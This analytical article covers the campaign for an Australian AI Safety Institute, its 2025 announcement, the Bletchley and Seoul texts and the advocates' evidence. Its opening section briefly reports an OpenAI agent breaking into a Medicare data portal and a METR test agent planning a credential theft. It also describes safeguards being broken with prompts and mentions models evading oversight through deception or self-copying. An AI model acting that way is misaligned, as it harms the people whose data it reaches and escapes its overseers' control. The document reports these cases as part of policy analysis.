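# The campaign for an Australian AI Safety Institute and its 2025 announcement

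## What AI safety institutes do and what Australia signed at Bletchley and Seoul

The Australian AI Safety Institute (the Institute) is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and advises Australian regulators and agencies on their risks. It belongs to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Department), the federal ministry for industry and technology policy. The government announced it on 25 November 2025. By then, Australians for AI Safety was campaigning for such a body. Experts and members of the public had signed joint letters under that name since July 2023, coordinated by a non-profit called Good Ancestors. Ministers instead attributed the decision to a promise Australia had made in May 2024 at an international summit in Seoul. Whether Australia made that promise depends on a few lines of text, which are hard to interpret without knowing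 what an AI safety institute does.

### Testing frontier models

An AI safety institute is a body that a government creates or backs to test advanced AI models and advise it on their dangers. It mainly studies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which governments adopted at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", together with narrower systems that could cause harm. Models drop out of this category as newer ones overtake them, so an institute has to keep choosing what to test. The UK AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it could not test every release. It chose models by estimating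 their danger from factors such as the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The British team usually started with questions that it could put to many models and mark automatically. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the language models it tested rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. But these scores are weak evidence of whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Specialists therefore spend time with the model to find out what it knows and try to break the safeguards its developer has built in, a practice known as red-teaming. When the institute and the company Faculty AI tried to break safeguards in 2023, simple prompts worked immediately and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

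Uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine, is harder to measure. The British team found that web search and language models mostly gave people the same information. In some cases a model's coaching and troubleshooting gave an advantage, but in others its errors could have left a novice worse off. The early evidence was limited. For cyber attacks, the team and the security firm Trail of Bits relied on expert judgement and had no comparison group working without a model.

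Testers also evaluate agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools such as a web browser with little supervision. In 2023, METR, a research group that tests agents, instructed one to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the experiment. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted an email, but failed to finish setting up the email account and fake website it needed. In June 2026, an agent from the American company OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

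An evaluation cannot certify that a model is safe, because the model may have abilities that the testers fail to draw out. The result depends partly on how hard they try. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out some rules agreed by governments that now compare methods internationally. Under these rules, evaluators should fix the purpose of a test before they run it, decide whether they want the model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and report their methods openly enough for others to repeat the work. The same governments have not agreed on how much to publish when the method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. In 2024 the British institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests.

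A regulator can order a company to do something and punish a refusal, whereas an institute of the British type tests, publishes and advises. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK institute's founding ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for decisions to release a model. A company could therefore see an alarming result and release the model anyway. The UK AI Safety Institute described its role as a "secondary check".

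Some bodies combine the two jobs. The European Commission's AI Office, which works with the institutes internationally, can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can fine them. Australia plans to divide the work. Under a proposal the government announced on 10 November 2026, a new regulator would enforce duties on frontier companies, including a duty to allow independent evaluation, and the Institute would provide technical expertise. The law firm Piper Alderman analysed the proposal in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Officials said the Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age. The government has not yet published draft legislation, and the Institute currently works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding rather than legal duties.

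### The British institute as the model

The UK government launched its institute at the Bletchley summit and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The department argued that a state body had to do this work because most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider could verify the results, and because tests that touch on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Besides evaluations, the department asked the institute to do basic safety research and to pass information voluntarily between companies, governments and the public. The United States set up its own institute in the month of the summit, and Japan followed in February 2024.

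The institute's original remit ranged from chemical and biological weapons, cyber crime and loss of human control to privacy, biased outputs and discrimination. One of its first published tests examined career advice from a language model. The model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time when the team described a teenager with affluent parents and an interest in French and history. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%.

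On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the career-advice study, although the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that its focus had been on security from the start. The US government removed "safety" from its own institute's name a few months later. A country that wanted to copy the model in late 2025 could therefore choose between a version that included bias and discrimination and one that did not.

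### Bletchley, November 2023

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, represented Australia at Bletchley. The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, which 28 countries and the EU signed, including China and the United States. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and were especially concerned about cyber security and biotechnology.

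The Bletchley Declaration's commitments were much weaker than its warnings. Its signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, including "relevant public sector capability", while accepting that approaches could differ with national circumstances. The Declaration did not commit them to setting up institutes, and a few specialists in an existing ministry could also fit that description. In *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, Husic said that the UK was establishing an institute and that Australia would work with it to share expertise, but he did not promise an Australian one.

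### Seoul, May 2024

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of Australia, nine other countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annex on AI safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement the next day.

In the fourth paragraph of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by participants to "create or expand" AI safety institutes, research programmes or other kinds of institution, such as supervisory bodies. The clause does not commit any participant to begin new work. Because the list offers alternatives, a country with a research programme but no institute would be acting within the clause.

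The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is no stronger. In it, the leaders "commend" work to create public or government-backed institutions, "including AI Safety Institutes", and declare a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They say joint steps "may include" exchanging tests and information about models.

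The ministers came closest to a practical promise, with plans to share good practice and test data and to collaborate on testing guidelines "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". This wording again did not commit countries to a particular kind of institution. The ministers were more specific about the dangers. They said severe risks could come from a model that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight by deception or by copying itself without permission.

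None of the three documents is legally binding. They set no deadline for creating an institution and no penalty for inaction. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) wrote after the summit that Australia had agreed to all three and would join the planned network, with the Department "coordinating activities across our AI ecosystem". It reported no plans for an Australian institute.

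### The network and the Paris Statement

Australia could join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without having an institute of its own. The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, and its founders described themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), which could include a department without an institute. Germany and Italy had signed the leaders' documents at Seoul but were not among the ten founding members, while Kenya, which had not signed, took the last place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Washington think tank CSIS. Australia has since contributed to the network's joint tests through Australian researchers, including exercises on how models work across languages and on whether agents leak data or assist fraud.

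After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade journalists Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described it as one of a series of such changes. Australia had announced an institute with "safety" in its title about two weeks before the renaming.

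At a third summit, held in Paris between the network's launch and its renaming, Australia agreed to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 11 February 2025. The UK and the United States, which had founded the first two institutes, declined to sign. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes the result as a reaffirmation of the principles that AI should respect human rights and be ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. The National AI Centre, the government's channel to business on responsible AI use, contributed to the preparations by hosting a leadership summit in October 2024. The Centre is now responsible for turning the Institute's findings into practical guidance for companies and the public.

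### How ministers later described Seoul

Husic left the portfolio on 12 May 2025, and the Institute was announced by Senator Tim Ayres, Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, and Andrew Charlton, Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy. Ayres (2025), in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, called the Institute "a commitment that Australia signed up to" in Seoul. Charlton said at the same doorstop that the government had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute at the Seoul AI Summit" and was now delivering on that commitment.

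The Seoul documents do not support this. On a more generous reading, a government that praises other countries' institutes and joins a network named after them has accepted a political expectation that it will build one too, and ministers may treat that expectation as a promise. But the Department's own 2024 account mentions no such promise, and the Australian AI Safety Institute's website is more careful, describing the Declaration as confirming "a commitment among countries to advance the science of AI safety". The ministers' version suited the campaign, whose argument that Australia alone had failed to do what it agreed to at Seoul also depended on the Declaration containing a promise.

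## The advocates' case and their campaign, 2023 to 2025

Australians for AI Safety began campaigning ten months before the Seoul summit, and most of its case for an institute does not depend on what Australia signed there. The advocates argue that frontier models may cause severe harm and that the Australian government lacks the expertise to judge those models. They add that Australia needs its own institute to influence international rules and avoid depending on other countries, and that people will not adopt AI they do not trust.

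The same few people made these arguments throughout. Greg Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors, spoke for the campaign. Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford University who wrote a book on threats to humanity's survival, supplied its most quoted line. Michael Noetel and Alexander Saeri, researchers at the University of Queensland, worked on opinion surveys that the campaign cited. Saeri was also a contact for Good Ancestors at the time of the first letter. The researchers' support for an institute is a reason to look closely at their survey questions.

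### Severe harm

The campaign is mainly concerned about weapons, cyber attacks and AI systems that escape human control. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) said that leading AI researchers put the probability of catastrophic outcomes at 10–50%. Two months later, Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) gave lower figures of 2–12% by 2100 from forecasters with a good record in prediction tournaments, and 2–25% from AI researchers and company chiefs. These figures are opinions about an event that has never happened, and they vary a lot depending on who is asked.

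Noetel used such forecasts to argue that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The comparison is weak because the airline figure of about 150 a year counts actual deaths, whereas his AI figure appears to average one possible catastrophe over many years.

The campaign also said that the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had, by the companies' own 2025 reports, passed danger thresholds for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This was an overstatement, because Anthropic and OpenAI described their extra safeguards that year as precautions, taken because they could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. The campaign had better evidence from the same month, when Anthropic disclosed that hackers linked to China had used its models for espionage.

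Critics have long called this focus misplaced. In 2023, academics and technology executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Information Age reported that digital ethicists and researchers called the statement hype that ignored the technology's real dangers. Their criticism is harder to sustain for cyber attacks now that an AI agent has broken into a Medicare data portal.

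A more difficult objection for the advocates is that a dangerous model built overseas does not by itself justify an Australian testing body. The leading companies test their own models, and the British institute tests some of them again. An Australian team adds protection only if it finds something the others missed, or if Australian agencies act on its warning when they would have ignored a foreign one.

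### Expertise inside government

The advocates complained more about a lack of expertise in the government than in the country as a whole. Sadler told a Senate committee in August 2024 that the National AI Centre did good work on adoption but that adoption competed with safety. He wanted an institute "on the UK model" whose staff would think only about the risks of next-generation systems. David Pocock, the independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, quoted this evidence with approval in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024) and noted that the term of the government's AI expert group had ended that September.

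Australia did have specialists. Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO, represented the country on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a regular expert review of the evidence. According to the Australian Government's *Second key update*, the Australian contributors also included the Gradient Institute, the testing company Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors itself. The government could have asked any of them for advice on a new model, or paid CSIRO to build a larger team.

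A narrower version of the premise holds. Panels and contractors are temporary, and none of these groups had a standing duty to test new models and brief ministers on them. Sadler's worry about competing goals is also a reason not to simply enlarge an agency that promotes AI. It applies to some degree to the Institute too, because the government placed it in the Department, which also promotes AI adoption.

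### Influence and dependence

Ord warned that Australia could end up with "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future". The fullest version of the argument appeared in The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), a commentary on the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank. The United States was deregulating its technology sector and racing China towards artificial general intelligence, a theoretical system that would rival human thinking. The commentary argued that this made American companies less likely to deal with dangers at the source, so other countries had to look after themselves. It also argued that a country that relies on others for technical knowledge of AI safety gives those countries leverage, as has happened in other areas of security.

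The commentary also made a tactical argument that an institute would not carry the political risk of regulation. An American industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, X and Meta had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI. The same submission urged President Trump to take up another Australian law, on payments for news, in trade disputes. The argument is shrewd, but it means that part of the institute's appeal was its lack of power over the companies, while the same campaign was asking for an AI Act that would bind them.

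Before it had an institute, Australia was a founding member of the International Network, its researchers took part in joint tests, and Zhu sat on the international panel. In its November 2025 statement, the campaign said that Australia "will join" other nations working through the network, although Australia had been a member for a year. An institute could still give Australia more influence there, because members compare testing methods and a country with its own testers has more to contribute than one that sends officials to meetings.

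The claim about dependence also needs narrowing. An institute lets Australian ministers get a second opinion on an American model from people who answer to them, but the ministers still depend on American companies for the model, for access to it before release and, in practice, for much of the information that makes a test useful.

### Trust, adoption and the Queensland survey

The advocates' argument with the widest appeal was economic and had little to do with catastrophe. They told ministers in 2025 that Australians would not use AI they did not trust, so safety measures would help the economy. The *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, by the charity Good Ancestors, cited an estimate from the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, that higher trust would make the economic opportunity 2.6 times as large. Even if that estimate is right, it does not show how much trust an institute would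 create. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, later made a similar case for the government's AI plan, warning that low trust could slow adoption and investment, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

The share of Australians who think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). But *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG study that the campaign cited for low trust, found that half of Australians use AI regularly. People evidently use tools they distrust, as they do with social media, though trust may matter more for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

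An institute also may not remove the obstacles people name. In Noetel's survey, 57% cited privacy as a barrier to using AI, and 32% cited distrust of the companies that make it. Testing frontier models for dangerous abilities would not address privacy concerns. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a Tech Policy Design Institute survey of more than 2,300 Australians, in which 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. That is better evidence for regulation than for an advisory body.

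The campaign's most direct evidence for the institute was a University of Queensland survey led by Noetel, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which had 933 respondents. On 25 November 2025, the campaign cited that month's survey as finding that 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and that 90% would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand AI risks. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to 26 November, the day after the campaign cited the results.

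A sample of that size is adequate. If the researchers drew it at random, the margin of error would be about three points for the 23% and two for the 90%. The problem is the question about the institute. Neither the campaign's statement nor Noetel's article gives its wording, and they apply the 90% to different things. In the article, nine in ten Australians say that a group of safeguards would increase their trust: mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Both accounts can be true if the researchers asked about each measure separately. But if nine in ten people approve of every safeguard described to them, their approval of one shows little about whether they prefer it to the others.

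A question of this type can show that few people object to an institute, but not that people would prefer one to a regulator, pay for one, or use AI more once it existed. Respondents can agree without giving anything up, and most had probably never heard of such a body. Even after the announcement, only 9% of Australians had heard of the Institute or the National AI Plan, according to the Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026). Most respondents thought both could work once the pollsters had explained them. The campaign's claim that the government's announcement responded to "public demand" goes further than this evidence allows.

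The wording of a poll question also affects how worried the public appears. In early 2024, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) reported in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* that 80% wanted preventing catastrophic AI risk to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The polling company Roy Morgan (2025) surveyed 1,413 adults by text message about human extinction within two decades, and one in four believed that AI posed such a risk. People can want to prevent a disaster they think is unlikely, so the two results are compatible, but a campaigner who quotes only the 80% makes the public sound more alarmed than it is.

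The 23% figure is more reliable, because people were describing an attitude they already held. It suggests that few Australians would be content to leave safety to the companies, though it does not show what kind of outside check they want.

### The 2023 letter and the first calls for an institute

In July 2023 the campaign sent its first letter, an open letter to Ed Husic, the industry minister, who had opened a consultation on AI regulation in June. The organisers summarised its four requests in *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a post to the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good and gives great weight to catastrophic risks. The letter asked Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside known ones, work with other countries on international governance and support AI safety research, but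 it did not ask for an institute.

In its 2023 press release *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Australians for AI Safety described the signatories as a cross-section of Australian AI expertise but did not say how many there were. One of them, Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University, wanted regulation to require transparency from AI companies. Sadler accused Husic of dismissing catastrophic harms as "darkly negative". The campaign did not request an institute in the press release, but it described testing bodies in Singapore and Europe and plans for a government lab in the UK, and said that Australia had proposed nothing similar. In November 2025 the campaign said the government was responding to calls "dating back to 2023", which was true of calls for AI safety in general, though the request for an institute came later.

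Good Ancestors also organised submissions to Husic's consultation. About 50 people had attended its workshops by the time the letter went out. Roughly 75% of those who gave feedback said they were likely to make a submission, and about 70% said they would probably not have done so without the workshop. This is normal for campaigns, but it means that the number of submissions on catastrophic risk partly reflects how well the organisers prepared. One person involved in the letter predicted that Australia was "essentially certain" to be a sceptical voice in international negotiations, but Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration less than four months later.

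By March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, Noetel, Saeri and Graham were asking for a testing body. The version of their article published in The Conversation (2024) lists first among its proposals an "AI safety lab" able to audit or monitor the most advanced systems. They listed a dedicated regulator separately, so they did not expect the lab to enforce anything.

### The Senate inquiry

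The Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024, giving the campaign a parliamentary audience for a specific request. Good Ancestors' submission, described in its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, explained how Australia could establish an institute to evaluate advanced systems, drive research on the safety of frontier AI and work with its counterparts abroad. The charity also recommended safety screening of synthetic DNA, a measure against biological weapons that would be useful whatever happened to AI.

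More than 40 Australian AI experts also called for an institute in a joint submission under the campaign's banner. They argued that Australia had not positioned itself to learn from or contribute to global work on systems that might match or surpass human abilities, and that people too often learn such lessons only after something has gone wrong. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* publicised the submission after a hearing in August 2024. It quoted the Seoul clause as a commitment to "create or expand" institutes, omitting the alternatives the clause allows.

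Other witnesses besides Sadler supported the idea at the hearings. Lee Hickin, who led AI policy for Microsoft in Asia, pointed to the institutes in the UK, the US, Japan and Korea and said Australia would benefit from taking part. Soroush Pour, the chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, warned of grave risks to public safety from the next generation of models and said an institute could help create an export industry. His company tests frontier models for AI developers and governments, so he had both relevant knowledge and a commercial interest in the result. After the committee heard what Canada and the UK spent on their institutes, Pocock said the expense seemed "very doable".

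The committee did not include the proposal in its 13 recommendations of November 2024. According to the International Publishers Association's summary, the first three concerned laws for high-risk AI and how those laws should treat general-purpose models. Others, in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report*, dealt with Australia's AI industry and with workers' rights and safety. Pocock took up the idea in his separate comments, recommending that the government fund "a national AI safety centre" in the next federal budget. In March 2025, the campaign acknowledged that neither major party had taken a position on the proposal.

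The government replied on 1 April 2026, after it had announced the Institute and funded it in a budget update. The Australian Government (2026) answered Pocock's recommendation together with eleven others, and pointed to the Institute's work on testing frontier models, advising regulators and cooperating abroad. Pocock got the body he had asked for, though later than he wanted. He had also recommended mandatory guardrails, but the government answered that existing laws would remain the foundation of its approach.

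Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space and had written to the inquiry in 2024, found the reply disappointing. Jay welcomed the Institute in an open letter, *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, but said that the government had ignored the two most important categories of risk.

### The 2025 election and the letter to Ayres

The campaign published its next open letter on 24 March 2025, shortly before a federal election. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) lists the letter's two requests, an Australian AI Safety Institute and an Australian AI Act that would turn Husic's proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI into law. The organisers chose requests that they thought a government could realistically grant. Both experts and members of the public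 could sign until election day, so the total is not a count of experts. The campaign later spoke of "hundreds" of signatories, who included Ord, Terry Flew of the University of Sydney, and Paul Salmon, a professor who studies human factors and safety.

Alongside the letter, the campaign launched a scorecard of parties' and candidates' positions on the two requests, and a tool for voters to email local candidates who had not declared one. The organisers thought the election might produce a hung parliament, in which independents and small parties would have unusual leverage.

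Australians for AI Safety reported the results on 30 April in *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Four parties fully backed both policies: the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots. Pocock and other independents also endorsed them. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes". The Coalition, then the main opposition, criticised the Labor government for holding roundtables and commissioning reports instead of acting, but did not state a clear position on either policy. The campaign's graphic marked Labor with a question mark as well.

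The scorecard therefore shows support from the crossbench but no stated position from the major parties. Labor then won a majority in the House of Representatives, so the independents whom the campaign had won over did not hold the balance of power there. The campaign counted tens of thousands of Australians who had used the scorecard, but that figure measures website visits, not how people voted.

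On 14 May 2025 the campaign sent the letter and its two requests to Tim Ayres, the new industry minister, and to Charlton. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) announced this and linked the requests to the government's own agenda. Treasurer Jim Chalmers wanted productivity gains from AI, and the campaign said that an institute and an AI Act would clear the way for them by building trust. It also said that Husic had promised at Seoul to set up an institute, but had been slow on both measures.

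The white paper Good Ancestors published at the time went further than the letter, adding proposals that a minister could reject and still accept the institute. The charity wanted Australia to host the next AI summit, recruit Australian experts working overseas for an advisory panel and strengthen the voluntary AI safety standard. It also raised the possibility of a global treaty, for 2026 and beyond, that could cap AI capability.

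When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, Good Ancestors repeated the two requests in *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit*. In November Kate Chaney (2025), an independent MP, published a white paper in which her first request was for an independent, well-resourced institute. She called it a "no-regret" step.

### Was Australia the only one?

In March 2025 the campaign argued for an institute by saying that Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul commitments without one. Commentary in The Strategist repeated the claim in April, and in May the campaign told the new ministers that every other signatory had met its commitments. The claim can only refer to the ten countries and the EU whose leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, because most of the 27 countries that backed the separate ministerial statement had no institute either.

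By May 2025, the claim was fair for most of the ten other signatories. The UK, the US, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore had institutes, and the EU had its AI Office. In January 2025, France had announced an institute that coordinates the work of existing state bodies.

Germany and Italy are the exceptions, as neither appears to have had a national AI safety institute in May 2025. On 30 April, two weeks before the letter to Ayres, the campaign itself named only Japan, Korea, the UK and Canada as countries where comparable institutes were operating, fewer than its claim covered.

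An advocate could answer that the EU's AI Office covers Germany and Italy, or that both countries fund research on AI safety, which the Seoul clause accepts as an alternative. The research argument would also excuse Australia, since Australian researchers were already contributing to the network's joint tests. The AI Office argument is more reasonable, but the campaign did not make it, and would have had to explain why two countries without their own institutes counted as having created one.

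Australia was therefore one of three signatories without a national institute, and the only one of the three that had helped found the International Network. This was already embarrassing for a government that had praised such institutes at Seoul. The campaign overstated the point, so ministers could easily have rebutted it, but they instead agreed that they had made a commitment.

### Conditions on the day of the announcement

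The government granted one of the campaign's two requests when it announced the Institute on 25 November 2025. Sadler thanked the government and said the result would not have happened without the people who signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. In the same statement, two researchers who supported the campaign set out what would make the Institute worth having.

Noetel said other parts of government already dealt with current AI risks and with adoption, so the Institute needed a head who concentrated on the safety of frontier AI and had "credibility in Silicon Valley". He reasoned that the head would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire, and negotiate with those companies for access to their models. An official without standing among developers might do neither well. However, the people with the most credibility in Silicon Valley often come from the companies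 that the Institute would test.

Saeri asked for enough money to attract such staff and for access to the computing resources to probe frontier systems. He also wanted a mission statement centred on frontier risks. Other problems with AI deserved attention, he said, but the Institute had to focus on those likely to cause "severe or even catastrophic harm". The campaign used the British institute as a benchmark, which had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

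Many specialists disagreed with Saeri about the mission. Late in 2025 Good Ancestors polled 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy, and Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported the results. Asked what the Institute should work on, 58.2% wanted it to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy, 30.6% wanted only catastrophic risks, and 11.2% wanted only the broader harms. The respondents were not a random sample of Australian experts. Because Good Ancestors, a charity that worries about catastrophe, recruited the respondents, one might have expected more support for a narrow mission.

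They agreed more on what would put them off working there. Ninety per cent said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker, and more than half said the same of a budget below $10 million a year.

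## Supporters with other aims, and the doubters

Most of the organisations that backed an institute were worried about scams, stolen work, discrimination or companies too nervous to invest, and had little interest in catastrophe. On the day of the announcement, Australians for AI Safety said support went well beyond AI experts and named four organisations that had already called for an institute: the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies; the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia; the Tech Policy Design Institute; and Prevention United, which the campaign described as a youth advocacy group.

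The Business Council and Electronic Frontiers Australia had both published the request and their reasons for it months earlier. The campaign gave no date or reasons for the other two, so the evidence for their support is the campaign's statement.

### The Business Council

The Business Council of Australia's *Accelerating Australia's AI Agenda* (2025), a three-year plan published in June, recommended an "Australian AI Safety Institute". The Council noted that it had already spoken favourably of one in 2024, in its submission on Ed Husic's proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Its support therefore predates the campaign's election letter of March 2025.

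The Council wanted a technical body that would develop standards with other countries, work out methods for testing AI systems for bias, security and accuracy, and do safety research on frontier models. Its staff would share their findings openly with regulators, industry and the public. The Council wrote that, "crucially", the institute "would not be a regulator". Chaney, the independent MP, said the same in November 2025.

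The Business Council of Australia's reasons were commercial. Agreed tests would create a market for assurance, in which companies pay outside specialists to check that their AI systems are trustworthy, and Australia could export those services. According to the Council's *Business Council unveils Australian AI report to secure leadership by 2028*, its chief executive, Bran Black, also said at the launch that an institute mattered because change is hard for many people. The Council's case did not rest on weapons or loss of human control. It scheduled the institute for the second year of its plan, after faster approvals for data centres and more money for the National AI Centre.

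The Council asked for more independence than the government delivered. It wanted the institute to have statutory independence, meaning that Parliament would establish it by law and a minister could not simply redirect it. But the Council also wanted industry to share the cost, and a statute that protected the institute from ministers would do less to protect it from companies that helped pay for tests of their own products.

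The Council disagreed with the campaign over legislation. It said that existing law, such as consumer law and the rules for particular industries, solves "perhaps 80 per cent" of potential issues, a rough estimate from a Senate hearing in May 2024. The Council wanted the government to review current law thoroughly and pass a general AI law only if the review exposed clear gaps. It also warned against regulating general-purpose models directly, as the EU had decided to do, because it thought the law should govern risky uses rather than the underlying technology.

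When the National AI Plan came out in December 2025, the Business Council of Australia's *National AI Plan an important step forward* listed the policies the Council had sought and the government had adopted. They included an AI Safety Institute and the use of existing laws "rather than creating a standalone AI Act". The campaign had asked for both an institute and an AI Act.

### Electronic Frontiers Australia

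On 26 March 2025, two days after the campaign published its election letter, Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA) protested against a government decision to pause work on the guardrails. *EFA calls for urgent legislative action on AI safety amidst global deregulation* listed an institute as one part of a legal framework. The framework would also require risk assessments in fields such as healthcare, law enforcement and finance, and ban uses such as inferring people's emotions or sorting them by biometric data. EFA's chair, John Pane, was worried about biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and threats to democratic processes. Like the campaign, EFA cited the Seoul Declaration as the reason Australia should have an institute.

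The government then kept the institute and dropped the framework. Pane said in Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA condemns Government's opportunity-first AI plan* (3 December 2025) that the Institute was "starting to look like a lame duck", particularly if it could not prevent the uses that other countries had classed in law as high-risk or prohibited. He compared the plan with the "light touch" privacy principles that Australia adopted for companies in 2000, which he considered an abject failure. In June 2026 Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026) asked a Senate committee for a binding AI law and an independent regulator, to be called the Australian AI Safety Commission.

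### Those who welcomed it afterwards

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, published its support on the day of the announcement. According to its *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025), unions had been campaigning for a "whole-of-Government response" to AI, but the ACTU did not claim to have asked for an institute. UNICEF Australia said it had urged the government to set up a dedicated AI safety capability "with children at its heart", naming deepfakes and apps that generate fake nude images as the dangers. Information Age also counted the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering among those that had earlier called for an institute.

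Joseph Mitchell, the ACTU's assistant secretary, wanted the Institute to make AI developers obey Australian law. He argued that workers had already lost livelihoods to AI, and the ACTU complained that developers had taken workers' content and breached their rights. Mitchell praised the government for ensuring that the Institute would be able "to hold developers accountable to Australian law and community expectations". He thought this was crucial because companies often build their models overseas.

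The government had encouraged this reading. Pollock (2025), in *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, reported its promise that the Institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". A week later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan, described a narrower role in which existing regulators remain responsible for dealing with harms and the Institute supports them with independent advice. Someone who expected the Institute to pursue a company for using an author's work without permission would have to go to a court or a regulator instead.

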